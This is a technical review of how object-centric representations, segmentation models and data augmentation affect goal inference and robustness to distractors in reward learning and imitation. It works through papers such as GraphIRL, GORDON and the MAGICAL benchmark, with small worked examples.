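Setting the screen's gate to 0 removes everything in that slot from the reward and leaves the vectors for the cup and the tray exactly as they were. If one vector described the whole image, no such cut would be possible, since any number in it might depend on both the cup and the screen. Slots could thus do for camera images what 19 labelled numbers did for Masked IRL. (A goal such as "cup on tray" needs a function of two slots rather than a sum over single ones, and some researchers build rewards on graphs of objects for this reason.)

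The training objective doesn't determine which gate to close. The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so a large screen contributes more to it than a small cup. Slots also don't resolve whether the cup or the screen is the goal, because the lab's recordings are consistent with both. A person could tell the learner which slot to ignore, but masking requires the same information.

Slot models do have the practical advantage of training without preference labels, so they can learn from unlabelled images in which the cup and the screen vary independently, even if all the judged recordings come from one room.

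### When objects can be recovered in theory

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can recover the objects without labels if the images meet certain conditions. The paper assumes that an unknown function f renders each image from K groups of numbers, one per object, and that the full image determines all these numbers. It also imposes two conditions on f.

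- Compositionality requires every pixel to depend on at most one object. A cup that casts a shadow on the tray breaks this condition, because the shaded pixels depend on both.
- Irreducibility rules out an "object" that is really two. Let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in a set S with respect to the underlying numbers. For any way of dividing an object's pixels into two sets S and S′, rank(J_S∪S′) < rank(J_S) + rank(J_S′). In other words, the two parts must share some information.

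If f meets both conditions, and the learned model is invertible and has a compositional decoder, then each learned slot describes exactly one true object.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose the cup and the screen each take three numbers to describe, and the model has two slots that hold three numbers each. If each slot held half of the cup and half of the screen, describing the cup would take at least four numbers, because its halves share information that both slots would have to include. The same goes for the screen. The slots would need to hold at least eight numbers but have room for only six, so the model would have to either lose information or use both slots to describe some pixels, which compositionality forbids.

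The theorem allows objects to be correlated, which is unusual for results of this kind, but it requires every combination of object descriptions to be possible. It therefore covers a strong correlation between cup and screen, but not the lab's recordings, in which some combinations never occur. The guarantee also applies only to the kinds of scenes the model trained on. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends it to new combinations of objects under a further condition, roughly that encoding an image made from recombined slots returns those slots.

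Separating an image perfectly into objects does not necessarily separate each object's attributes. Brady and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery of each slot's contents only up to an arbitrary invertible transformation, so an object's size and colour may be mixed within its slot. In Hwang and colleagues' test with two cubes, the goal was the larger cube and the distractor was its colour. Both belong to the same object, so dropping its slot would delete the goal along with the distractor. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) proposes a more general condition for recovering concepts, but notes that the condition may not hold for single attributes such as an object's position.

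### How the division goes wrong

The number of slots is usually fixed in advance, although the number of objects varies from scene to scene. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste et al., 2023) tested 225 combinations of training and test slot counts on scenes of simple shapes, where about 11 slots were needed. The paper separates the ARI into a precision score, which falls when a model merges objects, and a recall score, which falls when it splits them.

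Models trained with far too many slots split objects into pieces, while those trained with far too few merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training couldn't fix either problem. But models trained with about the right number still worked well with extra slots at test time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest training on curated images with a known maximum number of objects and adding slots later.

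That advice is harder to follow with photographs, because the right number of slots depends on what counts as an object. On COCO, DINOSAUR was best at separating individual objects with 9 to 11 slots, but best at separating classes of objects with 7. It grouped related things when it had few slots and divided objects into parts when it had many. It also has trouble with differences in scale. On street scenes, it found the nearby cars but grouped many small, distant objects with houses.

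If the cup and the screen share a slot, masking that slot removes both. If the screen is spread over three slots, masking one leaves the rest of the screen in the reward model's input. Chatzisavvas and colleagues show the second problem in image editing. When they deleted a slot to remove an object from a picture, parts of the object remained, and when they swapped backgrounds, traces of the old background remained.

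One remedy for surplus slots is to merge the two slots whose attention maps overlap most, weighting each by how much of the image it covers, and to repeat this until no pair overlaps by more than a set amount. On the PASCAL VOC photo dataset, this raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap for classes from 51.2% to 55.3%. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them left it at 51.2%, so combining the information in the slots seems to matter more than having fewer of them.

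Background leaking into object slots is the most worrying failure for goal inference. Locatello and colleagues found that slot attention typically spreads a uniform background over all the slots instead of giving it its own. They considered this harmless because the objects remained separate and the reconstructions were good, but it may not be harmless for a reward model. If the cup's slot contains the screen's colour, closing the screen's gate does not remove that colour, and a network can learn a large weight for even a faint signal.

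The usual test, the ARI, wouldn't reveal such a leak because researchers normally compute it on object pixels only. A mask that covers the cup and half the screen can therefore score as well as one that covers just the cup. Mean best overlap does penalize a mask that extends into the background. The ARI also favours merging. Chatzisavvas and colleagues raised it from 32.2% to 64.1% on one benchmark, but left it out of their comparisons because it can mislead.

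Slot order causes a different problem. Because slots start from random values, the cup may be in slot 1 in one frame and in slot 4 in the next. A reward model that reads "slot 1" would then switch from the cup to something else mid-trajectory. It can avoid this by applying the same function to every slot and adding up the results, as in the formula for R above, but the gates must then depend on a slot's contents rather than its number. Video models often pass the slots from each frame to the next to keep them attached to the same objects. Researchers are still working out how best to do this, and *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) and *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) both address the question.

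### Slots or segmentation models

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that researchers no longer need slots to separate objects, because segmentation models, which learn from large sets of images with object outlines, already do it better. They compared two segmentation models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with FT-Dinosaur, a refined version of DINOSAUR. On MOVi-E, whose scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, mean best overlap was 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur, 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM. Neither segmentation model had trained on scenes from this benchmark. HQES had trained on only 151,000 images, so the advantage doesn't depend on having the 11 million images used to train SAM.

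The comparison is somewhat unequal, because slot models learn without outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to avoid labels when they are available. That seems right for someone building a robot. The case for slots is stronger where segmentation models work badly, or where the aim is to understand how objects could be learned without supervision.

They then tested whether separating objects protects a classifier from misleading backgrounds. Their method cuts out each object, places it on grey, enlarges it to fill the picture and passes it to CLIP, a pretrained image classifier. The difficulty is deciding which cut-out to classify. One version picks the cut-out for which CLIP assigns the highest probability to the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. The other relies on how certain an ensemble of classifiers is about each cut-out.

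| Benchmark | Whole image | FT-Dinosaur masks, answer unknown | HQES masks, answer unknown | FT-Dinosaur masks, answer known | HQES masks, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 92.1% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 84.0% | 88.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 52.4% | 60.4% | 57.7% | 68.0% |

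(The first two rows give accuracy on the worst group of images, such as water birds on land.)

HQES masks did at least as well as slot masks in every comparison, but the near-perfect scores depend on using the correct label to select the mask. Without the label, the masks helped only slightly on Waterbirds and made results worse overall on ImageNet-9. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the version that uses the label as a test of the masks rather than a method for practical use. They conclude that separating objects is largely solved but selecting the right one is not. Selecting the right object is most of the problem in goal inference, where a reward model has no correct label to guide the selection.

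Cutting out objects can also remove information the goal depends on. Enlarging each cut-out to the same size discards the object's position and scale, so a reward for handling the larger of two cubes would need that information from elsewhere.

Misleading backgrounds may be only part of the problem. On CounterAnimals, which compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on those with uncommon surroundings. With the backgrounds removed, the gap was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues infer that many of the photographs taken in uncommon surroundings are simply harder to classify.

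Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, agree that good masks are a poor guide to whether a representation is useful, but their results are more favourable to slots. They connected slot models to a language model, trained it to answer questions about images, and compared the results with those from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. The slot models supplied 7 vectors per image, compared with 196 from DINOv2.

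On images with unusual textures and backgrounds, the best slot model answered 57.3% of questions correctly and DINOv2 58.4%, compared with 51.0% when random noise replaced the image. When the task was to choose between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one, the best slot model scored 83.2% and DINOv2 88.1%. Slots therefore keep much of the useful information in far fewer vectors, but in the first test they did not make the system more robust to unusual backgrounds. Singh and colleagues did not test segmentation models, so their results don't address the claim that those models separate objects better.

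They also checked whether correct answers came from the right slots. Their score counts a correct answer only to the extent that the slots with the most influence on it cover the objects the question is about. With the smaller of their two language models, the best slot model answered 67.6% of questions correctly but scored 13.9% on this measure. The score is only a rough guide because it depends on how one measures influence (a second method gave 9.5%). Still, the gap suggests that a system with separate slots can often give the right answer while relying on the wrong slots.

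## What object representations have changed in imitation and reward inference

Most robot experiments with object representations test imitation, in which a policy copies an expert's actions without inferring a reward. If such a policy still works in a new scene, we learn that the robot can find the cup there, but not whether a reward model trained on the same data would favour the cup over the screen. A few experiments infer a reward from objects and have a policy optimize it, so they bear more directly on goal misidentification.

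### Policies that copy an expert

Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) compared seven pretrained image encoders in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*. Some give the policy a single vector for the whole image, some give it one vector per patch, and two give it slots. The encoders stayed frozen while a policy learned from demonstrations. The tests used two simulators, MetaWorld (simple tabletop tasks) and LIBERO (cluttered kitchens, offices and living rooms), and five tasks on a low-cost real arm. In MetaWorld and on the real arm, Chapin and colleagues then added distractor objects or changed the textures or lighting.

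| Encoder | What the policy receives | Unchanged scene | Distractor objects | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | patches | 76% / 50% | 4% / 8% | 0% / 22% | 22% / 32% |
| DINOv2 | patches or one vector | 71% / 22% | 11% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 39% / 2% |
| Theia | patches | 75% / 32% | 65% / 32% | 28% / 28% | 48% / 22% |
| DINOSAUR | slots | 73% / 40% | 21% / 18% | 48% / 32% | 71% / 30% |
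| VideoSAUR, trained on robot video | slots | 76% / 72% | 49% / 24% | 35% / 50% | 65% / 58% |

(Each cell gives the success rate in MetaWorld, then on the real arm.)

The DINOSAUR model here runs slot attention on top of DINOv2, so these two rows come closest to isolating the effect of slots. In simulation, slots raised success rates from 3% to 48% with new textures and from 39% to 71% with new lighting. The gain was much smaller with distractor objects, from 11% to 21%.

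Distractor objects are the change that matters most for goal inference, and Theia, which distils several vision models into one, handled them best. In simulation, it beat the best slot model by 16 percentage points. On the real arm, it succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts, only two more than the best slot model, but the success rate of VideoSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR for video, fell from 72% to 24% with distractors. Chapin and colleagues observed that some slots had captured the distractors. A policy that receives every slot therefore still has to learn to ignore the ones that contain distractors.

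VideoSAUR's lead in unchanged scenes comes partly from its training data. Training its slots on 188,000 robot trajectories added 10 to 13 points, and none of the encoders without slots had such training. This version beat Theia by 9 points in LIBERO. In MetaWorld, it averaged 50% across the three changes, and Theia averaged 47%. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, also found that slots help when lighting, texture or clutter changes.

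Slots coped better with distractors in a second experiment, reported in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025). The simulated scenes contained several objects whose positions, shapes and colours varied randomly, as did the background. A policy learned each of three tasks from 2,000 demonstrations, using either SAVi, a small slot model for video, or one of two encoders that represent the whole image as a single vector. One of these encoders was R3M, which was trained on first-person videos of people.

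R3M did better than SAVi at pushing a red cube to a target in familiar scenes (88% against 69%). But when the distractors had colours absent from training, R3M dropped to 26% and SAVi only to 55%. Other changes hurt R3M much less, and it stayed ahead of SAVi with new backgrounds (70% against 60%) and new distractor sizes (76% against 56%). SAVi was the only encoder that worked at all for picking up the cube and moving it to a set position, with 56% in familiar scenes and 44% to 51% in changed ones. No encoder ever got the cube into a bin.

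The comparison is not quite even, because SAVi had trained on images of these scenes and the other encoders had not. The other single-vector encoder, DINO, failed every attempt at every task, so its results are weak evidence about such encoders in general. Still, the contrast with the first experiment suggests that slots may help most when the data already contain what a learner needs to tell the target from its surroundings. In this experiment, the demonstrations already showed distractors in many colours and places, and only the particular colours were new at test time.

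Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, held more of the set-up fixed. In their simulated task, PickCube, an arm grasps a red cube and carries it to a random position in space. The policy learned from 1,000 demonstrations, and the tests used cube and target positions that it had never seen. Only the encoder varied:

| Encoder output, from two cameras | Vectors per time step | Success |
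|---|---|---|
| Global DINO feature | 2 | 32.6% |
| Coarse grid of DINO patches | 32 | 31.7% |
| Slots from SPOT | 14 | 55.0% |

More vectors alone brought no gain, since the coarse grid has 16 times as many as the global feature. (A full grid of 392 vectors scored 1.0%, but memory limits forced that policy to work from a single frame, so the result doesn't isolate the number of vectors.)

All of these policies also received the target's location in each camera image, which the program computed from the simulator's true state. Without that input, the slot policy's success fell to 31.0%. Providing the target's location therefore affected success about as much as replacing the global feature with slots.

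Li and colleagues sorted the slot policy's failures by the arm's movements. Near misses, in which the gripper came within 10 cm of the target but the placement failed, occurred in 31% of episodes when the policy had no goal input, 21% when it had the goal's location in the image, and 2.5% when it had the goal's exact 3D coordinates. Failures to grasp the cube did not fall (7.5%, 7.5% and 12% of 200 episodes). The experiment doesn't show how slots affect either kind of failure.

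On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the slot policy succeeded 5.3% of the time. In 72% of episodes it never grasped the cube, which Li and colleagues attribute to the arm hiding the cube from one camera. SPOT processes each frame separately, so it keeps no record of an object once the arm hides it.

### Learning from video without action labels

Most video of people and robots comes without a record of the actions, so a policy has no actions to copy. Latent action methods infer a substitute from the video. In LAPO, one network takes two successive frames and outputs a short vector z, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. If only the robot moves, z is most useful for this prediction when it encodes the robot's action. A policy then learns to predict z from the current frame, and a decoder learns to turn z into motor commands from a small set of recordings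 with known actions.

If a film is playing behind the robot, z has to encode the film too. This is a distractor problem, though no reward is involved. Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, divide the video into slots with VideoSAUR and apply LAPO only to the relevant ones. They choose these slots as follows:

1. They start the slots from fixed learned values instead of random ones, so that a given slot tends to follow the same thing in every video.
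2. For each slot, they fit a linear regression that predicts the true action from the slot's contents, using a few recordings with known actions.
3. They keep the slot with the lowest prediction error, or the best two if the model has many slots.

In a detailed test on a basketball task, 32 to 128 labelled recordings were enough to make this choice, and the prediction error tracked the final policy's performance. The decoder used at most 2.5% of the data with action labels.

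Klepach and colleagues tested the method on the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run or walk in front of moving video, and on MetaWorld tasks with similar backgrounds. On both benchmarks, slots recovered about half of the performance lost to the distractors. On a scale where 1 matches a policy that copied the true actions, slots raised the average score with moving backgrounds from 0.13 to 0.24 on the Distracting Control Suite, where LAPO reached 0.35 on clean video. On MetaWorld they raised it from 0.31 to 0.48, compared with 0.65 on clean video.

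Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use a segmentation model instead. A person or program draws a box around the robot in the first frame, and SAM 2.1 then marks the robot's pixels in every later frame. The training loss counts only those pixels:

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô − o)‖² / ‖M‖₁

Here o is the true next frame, ô is the predicted one, and M is 1 on the robot's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Errors in predicting the background don't add to the loss, so encoding the background in z doesn't reduce it. The networks still receive the full frame as input, so they can use information about the ground or a tool that the robot touches. This selection step requires only the box, not action labels.

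They also reran the slot method, with a result that differs sharply from the original on one benchmark.

| Benchmark with distractors | LAPO, Klepach | Slots, Klepach | LAPO, Fechner | Slots, Fechner | Segmentation, Fechner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| MetaWorld | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two papers normalize scores differently and use different MetaWorld tasks, so only large differences within a paper are informative. On the Control Suite, slots nearly tripled the score in one paper and lowered it in the other. This may be because Fechner and colleagues trained the slot model for 25,000 steps, whereas Klepach and colleagues list 100,000. If so, the benefit of slots depends heavily on how well the slot model has learned to divide those scenes into objects. On MetaWorld, slots helped in both papers.

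The scores in the rerun came from decoders trained on 128,000 labelled time steps. On MetaWorld, segmentation came close to its best result with 2,000 labelled steps, while the slot method needed nearly a hundred times as many. But a method that used action labels from the start reached 0.57 on the Control Suite, so segmentation did not remove the need for those labels.

Both selection rules select the object that acts. This suits latent actions, because the actions move the robot's own body. But a reward usually depends on something else in the scene, such as the cup, and a box around the robot doesn't indicate which other object matters.

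### GraphIRL: a reward from boxes and distances

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) presents GraphIRL, a method that infers a reward from videos of people. GraphIRL discards the image early and keeps only the objects' positions.

1. A detector trained on YouTube videos draws boxes around hands and objects in each frame.
2. The program describes each box by the coordinates of two corners and by the distances from its centre to the centres of the other boxes.
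3. A network treats the boxes as a graph in which every object is linked to every other. For each object it combines a description of the object itself with a sum of descriptions of its pairs. The average over all objects is the frame's embedding ψ.
4. Training aligns pairs of videos in time, so that frames at the same stage of the task get similar embeddings.
5. The reward for a new scene o is higher the closer its embedding is to a goal embedding g, which combines the final frames of all the demonstrations:

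r(o) = −‖ψ(o) − g‖² / c

The constant c is the average distance between the embeddings of a video's first and last frames.

The alignment in step 4 determines what the reward can depend on. The program takes frame n of one video, finds its approximate nearest neighbour in a second video, and then finds that neighbour's nearest match in the first video. If this match is on average frame μ, the loss is (μ − n)². Both searches use averages weighted in proportion to exp(−squared distance), so that the network can learn from the loss.

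Suppose two videos each have three frames, and the cup's distance from the tray is 6, 3 and 0 in both. If the embedding is that distance, each frame leads back almost exactly to itself and the loss is close to zero. If the embedding is instead the colour of the screen, which stays blue throughout, all frames look alike, so each one leads back to the average frame number, μ = 2, and the losses are 1, 0 and 1. Alignment therefore favours features that change in the same order in all the videos over features that stay constant, even if the constant value is the same in every video.

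The baselines included XIRL, which uses the same alignment loss on whole images; TCN, which also learns from images by comparing frames; and a hand-written reward for each task. The demonstrations were videos of people, 162 to 198 for two of the tasks and 256 for the third, with varied objects and positions. The policy trained in simulation on the learned reward alone.

| Task | XIRL, simulation | GraphIRL, simulation | XIRL, real arm | GraphIRL, real arm | Hand-written reward, real arm |
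|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 48% | 100% | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 19% | 83% | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box | failed | close to hand-written reward | 6% | 53% | 60% |

TCN reached 16% on the first task in simulation. The real-arm figures come from 15 trials each, so GraphIRL's lead over the hand-written reward on pushing is 9 successes against 7. In simulation the lead was larger, 83% against 51%. This does not necessarily mean that GraphIRL inferred a better goal than the programmer's, because the hand-written reward measures only the cube's distance from the goal and so doesn't reward the arm for approaching the cube. GraphIRL's reward can also depend on where the hand is.

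In a simulated sweeping task, GraphIRL's advantage over the image-based XIRL came from handling changes in appearance. When the blocks changed colour, shape and size between the videos and the policy's training, GraphIRL succeeded 58% of the time with a gripper and 99% with a long stick, compared with 35% and 56% for XIRL. When the blocks looked the same, the two did about equally well. Modelling pairs of objects also helped. On the pushing task, the graph model scored 80%, while a plain network that received the same boxes as one long list scored 61% after equally long training. With only 49 videos, the graph model still scored 67%.

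These results are stronger evidence than a test that only ranks recorded trajectories, because the policy searched for high reward and mostly ended up doing the task. But GraphIRL had an advantage because it computed boxes from the simulator's record of object positions during policy training, without running a detector. XIRL had to score simulated images after learning from videos of real hands. Part of the gap may therefore come from GraphIRL's access to exact object positions, and its learned reward was never tested on missed or misplaced boxes during policy training.

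GraphIRL also masks information by leaving colour and texture out of its graph. The reward therefore can't depend on the blue screen or represent a goal such as sorting red cups from blue ones. The tasks contained few objects that were irrelevant to the goal, so the experiments hardly tested whether the network would ignore them.

### Which objects should count

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, extend this approach with an explicit rule for which objects matter. Their graph also records what kind of thing each object is. When the network averages over objects, object i has the weight

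w_i = (1 + (α − 1)·active_i)(1 − robot_i)

The indicator active_i becomes 1 once an object has moved far enough relative to the size of its box, and stays 1 for the rest of the episode. When α is above 1, objects that have moved get more weight. The robot gets weight 0 because its movement can dominate a video even though the state of the task depends on other things.

The reward is again closeness to a goal embedding, with a bonus when a classifier recognizes the final state. For long tasks, the program splits the demonstrations where this reward changes suddenly and trains a separate reward and policy for each piece. On four long tasks, the average success rate was 74.4%, about 35 points above the best learned or language-guided baseline and 25 points above a hand-written reward with access to the simulator's state. These gains are for the whole system, and splitting the tasks may account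 for much of them.

The rule that moving objects matter is a guess about goals that the videos may not support, though it is sensible for putting shoes in a box. For example, a ball that someone knocks off the table in passing gets extra weight. With the robot's weight at 0, the reward also could not represent GraphIRL's first task, reaching a marker, because only the arm's position changes in that task.

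To learn rewards from kitchen videos, *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) removes the hand's appearance but marks its position with a green dot. It does the same for a robot's gripper, so the reward model can use the hand's location without depending on whether the image shows skin or metal. The paper criticizes earlier work for painting the hand out altogether, which loses the information in its motion.

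### Two clean objects and the same ambiguity

Object representations separate the cup from the screen, but they may not identify the goal when the distractor is also an object. In CoinRun, the game whose agent ran past the coin, the coin always lies by a wall at the end of the level during training. Even if segmentation perfectly separates the coin from the wall, the training data don't show which one the player is trying to reach.

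The problem carries over to a reward like GraphIRL's. Let d_c be the player's distance from the coin and d_w the distance from the wall. If the coin always touches the wall and the player approaches head-on, d_c = d_w in every frame. Take the embedding ψ = a·d_c + b·d_w with a + b = 1. Every choice of a and b then gives the same embeddings, the same alignment loss and the same goal embedding, 0. Now put the coin 4 metres from the wall, with c = 1:

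| Weights (a, b) | Reward at the coin | Reward at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −4 | −4 |
| (0, 1) | −16 | 0 |

This is the same ambiguity as with the cup and the screen, but between distances instead of colours. Alignment filtered out the screen because it never changed during a video. It doesn't filter out the distance to the wall, which changes in exactly the order that alignment selects for.

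The selection rules don't distinguish the coin from the wall either. Neither object moves before the player arrives, so GORDON's rule gives them equal weight. In a regression from slots to actions, the two slots would predict the player's movements equally well. More generally, a rule that picks objects by how well they predict the demonstrations inherits every spurious correlation in the demonstrations.

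A slot model can even fail to separate objects that are correlated. On the MetaWorld tasks, VideoSAUR put the arm, the hammer and the ball in one slot, even when it had more slots than there were objects. Klepach and colleagues had expected separate slots. They attribute the result to recordings in which little varied except the starting position of the object to be moved, so training did not push the model to separate things that moved together. This did little harm to imitation, because the merged slot contained everything the policy needed. But a reward model that had to depend on the hammer and ignore the arm could not do so by selecting a slot. Segmentation models are less prone to this problem because they learned what objects look like from other images.

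That observation is the closest available evidence. There seems to be no published experiment in which a learner infers a reward from objects that are represented separately but always appear together, and researchers then move the objects apart to see which one the policy pursues. GraphIRL's pushing task could test this by placing a second object beside the goal in every video and moving it away afterwards. The existing results come from demonstrations that varied what appeared with the goal. The reaching videos, for instance, used 18 different markers in varied positions, so nothing visible had to accompany the goal throughout.

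One video with the coin away from the wall could help distinguish the coin from the wall as the goal, because the distance to the wall would change differently than in the other videos. Among 198 videos, only about 1% of pairs would include it. Those pairs might be enough, since the rest fit the coin and the wall equally well, but a network with a strong bias towards the wall could learn the wrong feature long before they had much effect.

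Object representations make it easier for a person to find and correct the mistake. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents whose decisions pass through named objects and the relations between them. This let them find and fix a previously unknown misalignment in Pong. Their agents trained on a given reward, but the same kind of inspection could work for a learned one. If a reward model has a separate input for the distance to the wall, a designer who knows that the player wants the coin can see that input's weight and set it to zero.

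## Data augmentation in imitation and reward learning

Data augmentation trains a learner on altered copies of the training recordings, which keep their original labels. The designer therefore assumes that each alteration leaves the goal unchanged. Augmentation can break a spurious correlation if this assumption is correct, but otherwise it trains the learner to ignore part of the goal.

### What an altered copy tells the learner

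Let g and g′ be alterations that the program draws at random from a set the designer chose. For a preference of trajectory A over trajectory B, the augmented loss is

L(R) = E[ −log σ( R(g(A)) − R(g′(B)) ) ]

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) turns a reward gap m into a probability, so this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss averaged over altered copies. For a policy π that imitates an expert, the corresponding loss is E[−log π(a | g(s))], where g alters the image s and the expert's action a stays the same.

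In the lab's recordings, the cup is on the tray exactly when the screen is blue, so the reward gap between a success and a failure is always w_x + w_z. If the program repaints the screen in each clip blue or grey with equal probability, the gap becomes w_x in half the comparisons, w_x + w_z in a quarter and w_x − w_z in a quarter.

| Weights (w_x, w_z) | Loss on the recordings | Loss after repainting |
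|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.362 |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 0.910 |

The copies break the tie without anyone judging a new clip. Some pair a success in front of grey with a failure in front of blue, which is a distinguishing situation, and the answer comes from the designer's claim.

If the program repaints both clips in a comparison the same colour, the gap is always w_x. The learner then has to use the cup, but no comparison constrains the weight on the screen. The weights (2, 5) fit as well as (2, 0), but they score a failure in front of blue above a success in front of grey.

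Small alterations also have little effect. If colour runs from 0 for grey to 1 for blue, and the program shifts it in each clip by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, the loss under the weights (0, 2) rises only from 0.1269 to 0.1273. The penalty on a distractor's weight grows roughly with the square of the alteration's size, so slight changes of shade in training hardly protect against a change from blue to grey.

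Now suppose the goal is to put red cups on the left tray and blue cups on the right, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each. In a fraction p of the comparisons, the program swaps red and blue on the cups but keeps the label, so the label now favours putting red cups on the right tray. The best-fitting reward model assigns the correct placement a probability of 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p = 0.1. When p = 0.5, the probability is 0.5, and the model has learned nothing about which tray is correct.

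Whether the claim is true depends on both the goal and the exact alteration. For example, if the goal is to put each cup on the tray of the same colour, rotating every hue in the image by the same angle preserves the matches, but recolouring the cups individually does not.

A designer can also change the label along with the image. In *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a red cube on a tray. A video generator repainted the cube blue, and a language model rewrote the instruction to ask for the blue cube. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction asked for the blue one, the policy trained with these copies succeeded in 9 of 21 attempts, while the policy trained on the recordings alone never succeeded. There were no trials with both cubes where the instruction asked for the red one, so the result doesn't show that the policy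 used the colour word to choose between them.

Kim and colleagues used another robot for a task in which colour was irrelevant. They took 100 demonstrations with black objects and made seven recoloured copies of each. Success with new colours rose from 0 to 19 of 40 attempts.

### Policy, reward model or discriminator

When designers alter a policy's training images, they claim that the expert would have taken the same action. When they alter a reward model's training images, they claim that the person would have made the same judgment, which often permits much larger changes. If the cup and the tray move together to the other side of the table, a finished task is still finished, but the arm has to move differently to get there. Nobody demonstrated that movement, so a policy can't learn it from an altered image labeled with the old action.

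Adversarial imitation has a third place for augmentation. A discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy earns reward by fooling it. The standard version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). If the expert's images have a slightly different shade from the policy's, the discriminator can succeed on shade alone, and its reward then has little to do with the task. Random alterations blur such clues. (Other methods, such as TRAIL, constrain the discriminator more directly.)

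### MAGICAL: does the demonstrator's intent carry over?

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether imitation learners pick up what a demonstrator wanted or only what the demonstrator did in one setting. A small robot with a gripper moves around a flat square that contains blocks of four shapes and four colours, along with coloured goal regions. Each of the eight tasks is scored from 0 to 1. The table gives GAIL's average scores with augmentation.

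| Task | Goal | Demonstrated setting | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | push the block to the opposite corner | 0.99 | – | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| MoveToRegion | drive into the region | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | – |
| MatchRegions | push in all blocks of the region's colour | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| MakeLine | put all blocks in a line | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
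| FindDupe | push in a copy of the block in the region | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| FixColour | remove the block that doesn't match its region | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| ClusterColour | group blocks by colour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| ClusterShape | group blocks by shape | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement. The designers chose arrangements from which a person could work out the goal, and they tried to rule out obvious misreadings, such as thinking that colour matters when it doesn't. A learner without human assumptions can still explain the demonstrations with a rule about coordinates.

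The test variants are meant to expose such rules. Five each change one aspect: the starting positions by up to 5% ("jitter"), the whole layout, the colours, the shapes, or the friction and motor strength. Another changes the number of blocks together with their shapes, colours and positions, and the last combines all the changes a task allows.

Toyer and colleagues used ten demonstrations per training run, did five runs per task, and tested each trained policy 100 times on every variant. They augmented the images by shifting them up to 5%, rotating them up to 5 degrees, adding pixel noise and slightly changing the colours. The behavioural cloning policy trained on these images, but in GAIL only the discriminator received them, because altering the policy's images made training unstable.

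| Method, average over tasks | Demonstrated setting | Jitter | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cloning, noise and colour changes only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Cloning, all augmentations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, all augmentations | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

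Augmentation raised GAIL's score from 0.44 to 0.72 in the demonstrated setting, but only from 0.09 to 0.22 when the layout changed. Much of that 0.22 comes from MoveToRegion, which has no blocks. The other six tasks with a layout variant averaged 0.14. In FixColour, the agent drove through a similar forward arc wherever it started.

Shifting an image by 5% covers arrangements close to the demonstrated one, which is consistent with the rise in jitter scores. But no augmentation in the set shows what to do when the block is on the other side of the square. Toyer and colleagues conclude that standard remedies for overfitting produce "narrow perceptual invariances", which don't suffice where the goal requires substantially different behaviour.

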